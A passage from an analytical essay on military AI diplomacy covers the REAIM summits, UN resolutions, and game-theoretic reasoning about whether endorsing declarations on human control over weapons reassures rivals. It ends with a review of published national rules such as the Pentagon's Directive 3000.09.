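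There are several explanations for why some states did not endorse the text. Delegates told Reuters that tension between the United States and Europe had made some countries hesitate to join any joint text. RSIS blames the delay of the summit, which the hosts had planned for the second half of 2025, and momentum seems to have faded in the meantime. Yasmin Afina, a UNIDIR researcher who advised on the process, said that some governments were uncomfortable with endorsing more concrete policies. Although the text only issues invitations, once a government has endorsed a list that includes "visits", others can ask when the first visit will take place. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want responsible limits but fear tying their own hands while adversaries move fast. Confidence-building measures are supposed to reduce this fear,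 but here it seems to have kept states from endorsing them.

Some observers think the UN's new interest in military AI has drawn states away from REAIM. RSIS calls this misleading because the Netherlands and South Korea also sponsor the UN resolutions. They do, but even if they regard the two tracks as complementary, busy foreign ministries elsewhere may decide that one is enough.

Thirty-three states are on both the 2023 and 2026 official lists of endorsers. Twelve are on the 2026 list only, among them Kenya, Pakistan, Ukraine and Austria. Twenty-four endorsed in 2023 but not in 2026. They include the United States, China, seven of the eight Arab states that endorsed in 2023 (all but Morocco), and Poland and the three Baltic states, which border Russia or its Kaliningrad exclave. The lists do not include reasons. The transatlantic quarrel could plausibly explain the absence of Poland and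 the Baltic states, which rely heavily on American protection, but it is a less obvious explanation for that of Kuwait or Tunisia.

The 2023 list also included several pairs of states with reason to fear each other: the United States and China, Armenia and Azerbaijan, and Greece and Turkey. By 2026 the only pair left was Greece and Turkey, both NATO members. Armenia endorsed without Azerbaijan, Pakistan without India, and Ukraine without Russia. The 45 endorsing states could improve their own practice by exchanging information, but most of them are not worried about one another's drones.

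### What the Global Commission asked for

At the 2023 summit the Dutch foreign ministry launched a Global Commission to turn the summits' principles into guidance. It had 17 commissioners under Byung-se Yun, a former South Korean foreign minister. They included the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the Chinese AI researcher Yi Zeng and the former Pentagon official Michael Horowitz.

GC REAIM's *Responsible by Design* (2025) takes its title from the idea that engineers and officials should build legal and ethical compliance into a system from the first stage of development. The commission made five core recommendations, which RSIS summarises:

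1. Base the development and use of military AI on ethical principles and international law.
2. Adopt national policies that guarantee human responsibility throughout a system's life.
3. Conclude a legally binding agreement to keep human control over decisions to authorise the use of nuclear weapons.
4. Set up a permanent mechanism for dialogue.
5. Create a central network of experts to spread knowledge and help states build capacity.

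The Pathways takes up the first two recommendations and, by RSIS's reading, leaves out the other three. RSIS may be slightly harsh about the fifth, because the text does recommend regional centres of excellence and "knowledge-sharing hubs", though nothing central. States adopted the recommendations that each could carry out alone and in its own way, and left out the treaty and the permanent forum, which would have tied them to one another. Six governments that had commented on the commission's drafts, including those of the Netherlands, Spain and South Korea, later endorsed the Pathways.

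RSIS finds the omission of nuclear weapons unsurprising because nuclear-armed states do not want conditions on how they use their arsenals. This explains why there is no treaty, but it doesn't really explain why the 2026 text has no sentence on the subject, since the United States, France, Britain and Pakistan all endorsed the Blueprint, which had one. The drafters may have removed the sentence to win back China, which had refused to endorse the Blueprint mainly because of it, but China did not endorse the 2026 text either.

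A permanent dialogue would probably have done more for confidence-building than anything else on the commission's list. Information exchanges help most when the same officials meet repeatedly and can ask why this year's answer differs from last year's. Seventeen months passed between the Seoul and A Coruña summits, and nobody had announced a host for a fourth summit when A Coruña closed.

### The move to the United Nations

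Right after the Seoul summit, the REAIM hosts began taking the subject to the UN General Assembly, where every state has a seat. The first result was resolution 79/239 of 24 December 2024, which affirms that international law applies throughout the life of military AI systems (UN General Assembly, *UNGA Resolution on AI in the military domain*, 2024). The resolution led to a report in which the Secretary-General collected the views of states and others and recommended a "dedicated and inclusive process" on the subject.

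Resolution 80/58 followed on 1 December 2025. According to the United Nations, 167 states voted for it, five opposed it, including Russia and the United States, and five abstained. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, says the resolution mandated three days of "informal exchanges" in Geneva, followed by a factual summary for the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament. The resolution did not start negotiations.

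Those exchanges took place on 15–17 June 2026, without the United States. *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes them as the first UN meeting of their kind. Many participants feared that AI would speed up decisions in combat and leave less time for informed judgment. Participants discussed a binding ban on AI in targeting systems, exchanges of information, and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. They reached no consensus on any of these, and Russia firmly opposed binding measures.

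States came closer to agreeing on procedure. Just Security reports that most wanted a new UN process, and that many saw an open-ended working group, which any UN member state may join, as the obvious choice. Several suggested that it focus on specific topics such as confidence-building measures. China supported a new process. Russia said it could accept one that worked by consensus and involved all the big powers, and proposed holding it in the UN Disarmament Commission. Any member can block a decision there, and American objections had already kept the commission from meeting formally that year.

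On 30 October 2026 the First Committee adopted a third resolution from South Korea and the Netherlands, with 171 states in favour. *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (Nguyen, 2026), on the South Korean government's website, reports that it provides for a "structured dialogue" on the responsible military use of AI. The phrase suggests something more regular than a single three-day meeting, though perhaps less than the working group many states had wanted. AP's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the separate UN talks on autonomous weapons ended in November 2026 with states agreeing to two more years of discussion and no firm limits.

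UNIDIR has opened a permanent centre on AI, peace and security in Geneva, and in October it announced a forum on military AI there. Its director, Robin Geiss, was vague about what the forum would do, according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026). The United States, Russia, China, Britain and France have never all supported the same REAIM text, but Geiss said all five had given money to the centre.

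### Can middle powers sustain it?

Before the third summit, Just Security warned that REAIM would no longer have a strongly engaged major military power unless China took a larger role, which it considered unlikely. It added that much of the world's AI technology comes from the United States. On this view, a norm that the leading developers ignore will not spread far. RSIS argues that REAIM was always a project of middle powers, states with diplomatic influence but without a superpower's resources, and that their leadership can keep it going.

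So far RSIS has been right that the summits would survive. On 19 June 2026 Kenya announced that it would host a fourth summit in Nairobi on 7–8 April 2027, ending months of uncertainty. Some of the remaining endorsers are also militarily important. Turkey makes the Kargu-2 drone that featured in the UN's report on Libya, Ukraine is fighting a war with heavy drone use, and France and Britain have nuclear weapons. If the Pathways lead these states to improve their testing and training, that would be valuable whatever Washington and Beijing do.

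But the RSIS reply is about whether the summits can continue and spread good practice. Confidence-building has to involve the states that fear each other, and middle powers cannot commit the United States or China to restraint. The European measures worked as they did because the Soviet Union and NATO had both agreed to them. By that standard, REAIM lost much of its value in Seoul, when China declined to endorse the outcome document, and lost more at A Coruña.

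At the Geneva exchanges, Russia's delegation called REAIM "destructive" and accused a narrow group of countries of trying to impose ready-made solutions on everyone else. The second charge is exaggerated, since REAIM's texts are non-binding and no state has to endorse them. It is also hard to feel much sympathy for Russia, which the hosts excluded for invading Ukraine and which favours a forum where it could block any result. But several endorsers have more reason to worry about Russia's weapons than about any other country's, and the exclusion means they cannot use REAIM to ask Russia about them. Inviting Russia might drive away Ukraine and perhaps other European states, so the UN track is probably the more realistic place for that conversation.

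Harjani (2026), in *Framing Expectations for the Fourth REAIM Summit*, thinks REAIM still has a role alongside the UN. The UN report and exchanges have not yet identified specific points of agreement among states, whereas the summits have produced three agreed texts and can address technical questions, such as testing, that do not suit the General Assembly. He advises Kenya not to make a fourth text its main aim. Working groups could instead write guidelines on particular issues, a permanent platform could bring in companies, and the regional consultations could do more to help states that lack expertise. Kenya seems to be thinking along similar lines. The Standard reports that Kenya's envoy, Philip Thigo, wants to move the discussion beyond broad ethical principles.

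Harjani's working groups would be well suited to carrying out the confidence-building paragraph of the Pathways. A group could agree on a common format for describing national oversight arrangements, or arrange a first exchange of visits between two endorsers that are not close allies. Greece and Turkey would be an obvious pair to ask.

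## What an endorsement tells a rival

Endorsing a declaration is easy for a government. Officials send a note, a minister perhaps makes a speech, and the country's name appears on a list. A government that plans to let software pick its targets can do this about as easily as one that would never allow it. A rival reading the list therefore needs to know how often each kind of government endorses. Game theorists have studied such problems for decades, and most of their results suggest that declarations like these tell a rival little, though some are more favorable.

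### When words carry information

Talk is "cheap" when the receiver cannot check a message and the sender faces no direct penalty for lying. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places cheap talk at one end of a scale. At the other end, the receiver can verify every message, so the sender can keep quiet but cannot lie. An endorsement belongs near the cheap-talk end, though perhaps not right at it, because a government might be penalized if others caught it lying.

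In cheap talk, the sender can tell the whole truth and the receiver can believe it if both always prefer the same outcome, according to MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *Cheap Talk*. If one side's gain is always the other's loss, the words carry no information, which theorists call "babbling".

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, proved that a sender whose interests differ somewhat from the receiver's will report only a rough range in which the truth lies. Under some further assumptions, the messages become more informative as the two sides' preferences become more similar.

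A small example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose human control in a country's forces has a score from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), and the rival considers every score equally likely. The rival wants its level of trust to match the score, while the government wants that trust to exceed the score by a small amount *b*. The government cannot credibly report its exact score, because it would always exaggerate slightly. But it can credibly say "weak" or "strong" if the dividing line is the score at which a government would be indifferent between the two words, which is 1/2 − 2*b*.

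With *b* = 0.1, the line is at 0.3. A government that scores 0.25 then admits to weak control because it wants trust of 0.35, and the 0.15 it would get by saying "weak" is closer to that than the 0.65 it would get by saying "strong". Once *b* reaches 0.25, the line falls to zero, so every government says "strong" and the rival learns nothing from the word.

Governments that fear each other are probably in this last position, since most would welcome far more trust than they deserve. A government does have one reason not to oversell its human control, which is that a rival who believes a person approves every shot will read a malfunction as a deliberate attack. But that is unlikely to outweigh the wish to look responsible.

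### How a cost can make a promise believable

A promise becomes more informative if making or breaking it hurts a dishonest government more than an honest one. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways leaders can arrange this. They can tie their hands by promising something in public, so that their domestic audience will punish them if they break the promise. Or they can sink costs by paying up front for an action such as mobilising troops.

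Fearon's framework covers threats as well as promises. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd, 2000) examines two states that might both prefer mutual restraint but can't be sure of each other. Its main result is that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of cooperation. One state makes a gesture that would hurt it if the other took advantage. The gesture has to be risky enough to put off a state that plans to cheat, but not so risky that a nervous honest state won't try it. Yoder and Haynes (2020) note that there is little empirical work on reassurance between states. They tested Kydd's model in laboratory experiments and reported strong support for it. An endorsement exposes the endorser to almost no risk, so a nervous honest state can easily make one, but it won't put off a state that plans to cheat.

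Imbrie, Daniels and Toner applied this literature to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a brief for CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University. They call a signal costly if backing down will hurt the sender politically, reputationally or financially. They also use a longer list of mechanisms from Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*. The table gives their AI examples and adds the difficulty of applying each mechanism to a promise of human control.

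| Mechanism | When the state pays | Examples from CSET | Difficulty for a promise of human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later, if it breaks the promise | Policy statements, votes in multilateral bodies, public commitments to test models | Somebody has to detect the breach |
| Sunk costs | At the start, whatever it does later | Licensing rules, test facilities | A test range is equally useful for weapons that nobody supervises |
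| Instalment costs | Later, whatever it does | Sustained verification, tools that account for AI chips in data centres | The rival has to see that the payments continue |
| Reducible costs | At the start, but later conduct can win some of it back | More interpretable models, alternative designs for AI-enabled systems | The rival has to know the design |

This classification makes the Political Declaration a costly signal because it is a public commitment. That seems generous, since a public statement ties a government's hands only if an audience would notice a breach and care about it, and outsiders would find the Declaration's promises very hard to check. *Decoding Intentions* acknowledges the trade-off between openness and security. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* adds that governments must choose how and through which channels to reveal a capability, as well as whether to reveal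 it. It also says that signals are stronger when governments and companies send them together. For drones, that might mean a ministry promising an approval step and the manufacturer selling only models that require one.

Money alone does not solve the problem. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) asked how the United States could convince adversaries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They concluded that sunk costs would work badly, because an aggressive state has even more to gain than a restrained one from keeping its adversaries calm. It would spend just as much, wait until it had the advantage and then attack. Their scenario is extreme. A state gains much less by secretly removing the approval step from some of its drones, so a smaller penalty might deter it. But here too, a signal separates honest from dishonest governments only if they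 lose different amounts by sending it.

Rewards for endorsing a declaration make it harder for a rival to judge a state's intentions from its endorsement. The model in *Trust, cooperation and the tradeoffs of reciprocity* shows that a state which reliably rewards cooperation gives hostile states a reason to cooperate too, so cooperation reveals less about who is friendly. If endorsers get seats at meetings, training and good publicity, governments with no intention of changing anything will also want to endorse.

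### How far belief should move

Bayes' rule makes it possible to say how much an endorsement should change a rival's mind. It is easiest to use with odds, meaning the probability that a state keeps human control divided by the probability that it doesn't:

*new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio*

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the act if the state keeps control, divided by its probability if the state does not. The figures below are invented.

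Suppose a rival thinks there is a 50% chance that a state will comply with the declaration, which is odds of 1. It also thinks that 90% of states that would comply would endorse the text, and so would 80% of those that wouldn't. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.8 = 1.125, so an endorsement raises the odds to 1.125 and the probability to 1.125 / 2.125, or about 53%.

Now suppose the state also does something that 60% of keepers but only 20% of non-keepers would do. The ratio is 3, so the odds rise to 3.375 and the rival's belief to about 77%. Nearly all of the change comes from this second act, which would have raised the belief to 75% without the endorsement.

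In this example a refusal to endorse is more informative than an endorsement. Ten per cent of keepers and 20% of non-keepers refuse, so the likelihood ratio is 0.5 and a refusal lowers the rival's belief that the state is a keeper from 50% to 33%. In general, the act the rival thought less likely moves its belief further. Averaged over what the state might do, the rival's new belief has to equal its old one, because otherwise it should already have changed its mind. Here the rival thought an endorsement 85% likely, so a small rise in belief after an endorsement has to balance a large fall after a refusal, which was only 15% likely.

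| Imagined situation | Keepers who endorse | Non-keepers who endorse | Belief after endorsement | Belief after refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The basic case | 90% | 80% | 53% | 33% |
| Almost everyone joins | 99% | 90% | 52% | 9% |
| A demanding text that few accept | 30% | 5% | 86% | 42% |
| States decide mostly for unrelated reasons | 50% | 45% | 53% | 48% |
| Honest governments hesitate and careless ones don't | 60% | 80% | 43% | 67% |

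In the last row, endorsing makes the rival more suspicious. This could happen if careful ministries send every text to their lawyers and decline what they can't guarantee, while others endorse without much thought. Some governments hesitated over the concrete measures in the A Coruña text, but nobody knows whether they were the more honest ones.

The kind of declaration in the third row would give a rival the most information, but the Political Declaration moved away from it. Lawfare (2024) reports that no country besides the United States publicly signed on to the stricter February draft, while more than 50 accepted the looser November version. The wording may not explain the whole increase, since wider consultation probably helped too. But if Washington loosened the text so that more kinds of government could accept it, each endorsement became less informative.

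Real refusals are also harder to interpret than those in the table. China objected to the Seoul text over nuclear weapons, so a rival can learn little from its refusal about who controls Chinese drones. At A Coruña, some states didn't endorse because of the transatlantic quarrel. The fourth row is probably the closest match for that summit, and a rival should infer almost nothing from a missing name.

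A rival's conclusion depends heavily on its starting belief. A rival that gives a state only a 10% chance of keeping human control would raise that estimate to 11% after the endorsement and to 27% after the second act. So the governments that most need reassurance will still be suspicious after evidence that would satisfy a neutral observer.

A state builds little trust by endorsing one text after another, because it usually has the same motives each time. Even if a rival treated endorsements at The Hague, Seoul and A Coruña as independent, with a likelihood ratio of 1.125 each, its confidence would reach 59%. A "second act" that merely follows from the endorsement, such as a press release announcing it, also adds little.

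What a rival learns from an endorsement can also go out of date. Patell and Guest call this the "type shift" problem. In most models a state's character is fixed, but real governments replace their leaders and change their minds. The United States, for example, endorsed the first two REAIM texts but not the third. Patell and Guest think regular diplomacy can help because it refreshes the assurances, even though private assurances are a standard example of cheap talk.

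### Would anyone punish a broken promise?

If voters punished leaders for breaking their word on military AI, even a non-binding endorsement would constrain a government. This would reassure a rival only if voters really would punish their leaders and the rival expected them to.

Takei, Moon and Imada (2026) tested the second condition in *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*. In October 2025 they gave 1,404 Americans a story about a fictional Country A, which objects to a US military base in a neighbouring country. In one version its leader threatens to remove the base by force and then does nothing, and in the other the leader makes no threat. Respondents judged whether the people of Country A approved of their leader. The share who thought so was 28.6 percentage points lower after the empty threat. The drop was similar whether Country A was a democracy (27.1 points) or a dictatorship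 (30.0 points), and the difference could easily be due to chance.

This is encouraging for the theory, and it suggests that autocrats can tie their hands too. But the experiment concerned a threat, and everyone in the story could see that the leader had backed down, which would not be the case if a leader quietly let software choose targets. The respondents were also members of the public, not officials. Takei and colleagues mention historical evidence that Khrushchev paid little attention to Kennedy's domestic costs during the Cuban missile crisis.

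Whether voters punish broken promises is less clear. Chaudoin (2012) ran a survey experiment in which some respondents learned that their leader's trade policy broke an international agreement. Respondents with no opinion on trade reacted to the breach, but those who already supported or opposed free trade hardly did. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, particularly if the country seemed to benefit. Experiments on promises of peace have given mixed results.

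*International Law and Public Attitudes Toward Torture* (Wallace 2013) used experiments in two US national surveys to vary the kind of international commitment that respondents read about. Whether the rule was binding made little difference to their attitudes, but a precise rule, or one that a third party enforced, had more influence. If this carries over to military AI, the Political Declaration's non-binding status is a smaller weakness than its vague wording and lack of third-party enforcement. A government could make a non-binding promise more politically damaging to break by stating it precisely.

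Vague wording also gives a government more ways to answer an accusation. *Strategies of Contestation* reports a survey experiment on alleged violations of rules on torture, trade and chemical weapons. In the experiment, governments could reduce the backlash by disputing the allegation, and could sometimes turn it to their advantage, although their supporters' views on foreign policy limited how far they could do this. A minister accused of removing human control from a weapon could reply that the level of control was "appropriate", and few voters could tell whether this was true.

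### What publics think of weapons without human control

Voters are more likely to punish a leader for dropping human control if they dislike the result. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States and China, in January 2026. Respondents rated six military uses of AI on a seven-point scale from "not at all appropriate" to "completely appropriate". The uses ranged from analysing satellite images to a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention.

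The last of these was the least popular in every country, so people seem to care about human control over killing. But its average rating fell below the midpoint of the scale only in the United Kingdom, where it was 3.89. Respondents who objected in principle to machines making life-and-death decisions rated that weapon somewhat lower, but this objection hardly affected support across all six uses together. How much people thought society would benefit from AI predicted that overall support far better.

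A government that removed its approval step might therefore face a fairly tolerant public. But the phrase "defence system" may have made the weapon sound more acceptable than an attack drone, and respondents were not told that their government had promised something else.

Opinion could also change with events. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* describes an experiment by Rosendorf, Smetana, Vranka and Dahlmann in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Information about the risk of hitting the wrong target affected opinion similarly in all four countries, but whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. Horowitz and Maxey (2026), in *Morally opposed?*, argue that how stable people's attitudes are depends on moral conviction and on whether they object to the weapon itself or to its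 results. Someone who objects only to the results could come to accept autonomous weapons if they seemed accurate, and turn against them after a massacre.

Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025), in *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, varied the level of autonomy in three American survey experiments and measured support for using force, trust in the system and how much people blamed drone operators for civilian deaths. To test audience costs directly, researchers would also have to tell some respondents that their government had endorsed a promise of human control before it fielded the weapon. Without such a test, the idea that voters would punish a government for breaking that promise has only weak support.

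### Allies, reputation and procurement

Allies are better placed than voters to notice a breach, because allies train together and sometimes buy the same equipment. They could complain, or keep the offending weapon out of joint operations. But an ally also benefits from its partner's strength, so it may prefer to say nothing or to complain privately, and the rival would learn nothing from a private complaint.

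A state's reputation may also suffer more widely. AMC Insights (2026) argues that the Oslo process, in which a group of willing states negotiated a ban on cluster munitions, damaged the reputations of countries that use them, even though the largest military powers stayed out. It recommends the same approach for autonomous weapons. The comparison is hopeful but imperfect, because cluster munitions leave unexploded bomblets that a journalist can photograph, while a missing approval step leaves no such visible evidence.

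Rivals might react strongly if they did discover one. Just Security's *The Path to War is Paved with Obscure Intentions* cites research suggesting that national security experts are less forgiving of errors by AI-directed systems than of human errors. They may retaliate to "punish the rival for delegating lethal decision-making to a machine". This makes exposure more damaging, but it also gives a state without human control a stronger reason to claim that it has some.

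All of these mechanisms have the same weak point, which is that they depend on cheating being discovered. If the chance of discovery is 5%, the penalty has to be more than twenty times the gain before cheating stops being worthwhile. Few governments would expect a penalty that large for breaking a political promise.

Procurement looks more promising because the state pays whether or not anyone catches it cheating. Suppose a ministry buys drones that cannot release a weapon without an operator's command, and trains enough operators to consider each attack. A government that wants human control would spend much of this money anyway. For one that doesn't, the money is wasted, because it gets slower drones and hundreds of operators it has little use for. This difference in cost makes the purchase informative to a rival.

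A rival could partly observe whether a state has the means to keep people in control of its strikes, because budgets and recruitment are easier to follow than software. An air force with thousands of drones but only a few dozen operators could hardly claim that a person considers every strike. But the software could still change, so the equipment shows only that human control is possible and affordable, and endorsing the Political Declaration does not oblige a state to buy anything.

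### What a declaration can do without convincing a rival

Defenders of declarations can accept all of this and still think them worthwhile. Many governments already want restraint, or at least competent testing, but have difficulty agreeing on what it should consist of. The cheap-talk objection is much weaker among these governments because they have little reason to deceive one another. If two allied navies would each adopt the same rules for supervising drones provided the other did, a common text lets them settle on one version and adopt it.

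The text gives endorsing states a shared vocabulary, so an official from one can ask another how it defines the uses of a system or trains people against automation bias, and both will know what the question refers to. AMC Insights points out that standards tend to spread once they exist.

A declaration can also help people inside a government who were losing an argument. A test engineer who wants three more months before a drone enters service can point out that the minister endorsed "appropriate and rigorous testing". Legislators and journalists can ask what the ministry has done since. They can all do this without a legally binding text, and Wallace's results suggest that much of the public wouldn't mind that the text isn't binding. Chilton and Linos, two law professors who reviewed experiments on international law and public preferences, also note that non-binding norms can shift opinion.

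This is a good defence of declarations as a way to improve practice, though it is weaker if most endorsers only promised what they already did. It is less convincing for confidence-building between enemies. Two rivals might both prefer a world in which people approve every strike, but each also gains if the other slows down, whatever it plans to do itself. Both therefore have a reason to recommend restraint and claim to practise it, so once again neither can learn much from what the other says.

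Internal critics might eventually matter even to a rival. If they succeed, the endorsement has changed what the state does, whereas Bayes' rule in the example above measured only what the endorsement revealed. A foreign embassy could notice some of this by reading parliamentary questions and reports of budget disputes or a delayed weapon. It would see much less in a country where officials cannot criticise the armed forces in public, leaving a rival with little evidence beyond the endorsement itself.

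## Publishing national rules on autonomous weapons

A government that wants to do more than endorse a declaration can publish the rules its own forces follow. It can do this without a partner, and rivals can read the rules directly. The best-known example is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in November 2012 and replaced in January 2023. The current text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is free to download.

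### What the American directive requires

The directive requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Its glossary defines "failure", "operator" and "specific target group", but not this phrase. Because the rule concerns design, a weapon only has to allow such judgment, and a commander might exercise it just once, when releasing the weapon.

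Other requirements are more definite. A weapon must finish its attack within the period and area its commander intended, or else break off or get an operator's input. Its controls must give trained operators clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The directive also reprints the Pentagon's AI principles, which require that engineers be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The Political Declaration mentions deactivation only as an example of a safeguard. A rival comparing the two documents will find that Washington holds its own forces to a stricter written standard than it asks of other endorsers.

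The glossary also defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", because removing the risk entirely would mean never attacking anything.

### Which weapons need senior approval

The directive classifies a weapon mostly by who selects its targets. The weapon is semi-autonomous if an operator selects them and autonomous if it can select them itself. An operator may select a whole group, such as a particular flotilla, but not a general class, such as a model of tank. A drone sent to attack a specific tank platoon selected by an operator is therefore semi-autonomous, while the same drone sent to find any tank of a given model is autonomous.

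The table applies the directive's definitions to some simple cases.

| Weapon and use | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A homing missile fired at a ship the crew has chosen | No | Semi-autonomous |
| A drone that searches an area for any tank of one model | Yes | It selects its own targets |
| A supervised gun that shoots down missiles attacking a crewed ship | No | Exempt as local defence against equipment |
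| A supervised gun that protects a deployed uncrewed vessel from attacking drones | No | A separate exemption covers the defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels |
| A supervised gun that selects people as targets to protect a base | Yes | The defensive exemptions cover only attacks on equipment |
| A jammer that chooses which enemy radars to disrupt | No | Exempt as non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment |
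| An approved drone with new software for very different targets | Yes, again | The earlier approval no longer covers it |
| A mine or an autonomous cyber weapon | No | Outside the directive altogether |

Three officials must approve a weapon before formal development: the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They examine the design, the plans for testing and a preliminary legal review. A second approval is required before fielding, when the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. The officials then require a demonstration that the controls, doctrine and training allow appropriate judgment, test results showing that engineers can reprogram the system fast enough to correct unwanted behaviour, and a completed legal review.

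Formal development starts only after a preliminary design review, so a laboratory can do a good deal of work on an autonomous weapon before the three officials see it. But they must approve a prototype before troops use it in operations, because the directive counts such use as fielding.

In cases of "urgent military need", any of the four officials involved in these reviews may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive them. The waiver clause covers only the senior reviews and the checks that are part of them. The human-judgment standard, the testing rules and the armed services' duty to conduct legal reviews still apply, because they are in other parts of the directive. The clause sets no time limit on a waiver and does not require public notice of one.

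### What changed in 2023, and what may change next

The 2012 directive had a ten-year term, according to Lawfare, and the Pentagon rewrote it mainly to make it clearer. Breaking Defense reported that it grew from 15 pages to 24, with a flowchart, a set of ethical principles and a working group to advise on reviews, but no major new limits on autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch (2023) also found no radical change and called the new version an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks.

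Some changes are easy to miss but still matter. A new exemption lets weapons that defend drones and uncrewed vessels skip senior review. Another change requires technologies and data sources that the Pentagon's "relevant personnel" can audit and explain.

The Federation of American Scientists quoted the 2012 definition of an autonomous weapon, which referred to "a human operator"; the 2023 definition refers only to "an operator". The edit did not change the meaning, because the 2023 glossary defines an operator as "a person". But a rival who had only a summary or a poor translation could easily have concluded that software could now be the operator.

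The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive has never before had a fixed revision cycle. The deadline fell on 3 September, but no new version seems to have been published by early December, so the 2023 text is still the latest that rivals can read. Meanwhile, the Pentagon has continued to develop the forces that will use such weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November under which a new four-star command for drones should reach initial capability by October 2027.

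Foreign governments cannot tell whether the Pentagon is late in updating its directive on autonomous weapons or has changed it without publishing the new version, unless that version leaks. Congress should be able to tell, because the defence act for 2024 requires the Pentagon to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive.

When a new version of the directive appears, a rival should probably check the definition of an autonomous weapon first. *Defining Autonomy* criticizes officials for still applying the term to drones and munitions, although software that commands many drones at once may soon decide what they strike. It argues that the directive should cover that software too, which would bring more systems under review. Just Security prefers to tighten the existing definitions and warns that people routinely confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous"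 and "operator-supervised". A new exemption, a looser waiver clause or the loss of the human-judgment standard would suggest that the rules were being loosened.

### What other governments have published

The British Ministry of Defence published a policy called *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* in 2022 and a more detailed directive on dependable AI, JSP 936, in 2024. The policy opposes weapons that would operate without human involvement suited to the context. It also explains that a ship might have to fire at very fast missiles before a person could react. Publishing this in advance is useful because rivals should then not be surprised if a British warship's defences fire within a second.

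*The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) calls for mandatory testing and for transparency about how Britain implements its published rules. The government plans to spend more than $6.6 billion on autonomous systems by 2030, and an agreement with Ukraine gives it battlefield data for training its military AI. If two British specialists still have to ask for openness about how the ministry applies its rules, a foreign officer reading the same documents is unlikely to know more.

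NATO adopted six principles for military AI in 2021, covering lawfulness, responsibility, explainability, reliability, governability and bias. They closely resemble the five Pentagon principles that the American directive reprints. But NATO has no office that approves or refuses a member's weapons, so a rival can learn the alliance's common vocabulary from the principles but almost nothing about any one member's army.

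China's main statements on autonomous weapons are about what the world should prohibit. In a 2022 paper for the UN expert group on these weapons, it described an unacceptable weapon as one that is lethal, acts without human control throughout its task, cannot be stopped once started, kills indiscriminately and learns in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five features, as the list seems to imply, the definition covers weapons that hardly any armed force would want, and a drone that could be switched off mid-task would be acceptable. In a 2021 paper, China called more generally for human control over weapons. It does not appear to have published anything like the American directive, which names the officials who must approve a weapon and lists exemptions.

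Russia has told the UN group that people should keep control of autonomous weapons but that each state should decide how. This rule is so loose that it gives other governments very little to hold Russia to. In July 2026, according to Cole and Wilkinson, a fully autonomous Russian drone killed three Ukrainian civilians, reportedly the first documented case in Ukraine of civilian deaths from a weapon with no human involvement. If accused of breaking its own rule, Moscow could reply that an officer exercised control by choosing the drone's area and targets beforehand.

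### What a rival can learn from the rules

A rival's embassy can learn from the American directive which under secretaries approve autonomous weapons, and can then notice if one of those posts stays empty or loses its staff. The directive also makes the Pentagon's operational testing office responsible for setting test standards and evaluating the systems it oversees. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. Without the directive, an outsider might not have realized that the cut could affect autonomous weapons.

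The published text also lets people notice when officials contradict it. In June 2026, NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quoted a Pentagon official as saying that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". The directive contains no such rule, and it sets out how officials may approve weapons that select their own targets. The official may have meant only that a person always stays responsible, but a rival who had only that statement would have thought US policy was much stricter than it is.

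How the Pentagon applies its rules is much harder to learn. After the 2023 update, DefenseScoop (2023) repeatedly asked the department how it was carrying out the new reviews, but it did not say. Readers of the directive can't tell how many weapons, if any, the three officials have reviewed, whether they have ever refused one, or how long an operator looks at a screen before pressing a button.

*The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes an October study by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog. Pentagon officials acknowledged that weapons and other projects with AI do not always closely follow the department's general guidelines for AI. This is a good reason to treat any published rule as evidence of what a ministry wants rather than of what its staff do, though it doesn't show that anyone has skipped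 a review under Directive 3000.09.

### Figures that would add information

A government could make its rules much more informative by publishing a few numbers each year:

- how many weapons senior officials reviewed before development and before fielding, and how many they approved, refused or sent back for changes;
- how many waivers they granted, and how many were still in force at the end of the year;
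- how many systems fell under each exemption;
- how many approved weapons came back for a new review after a change;
- how many failures and near misses the armed forces recorded.

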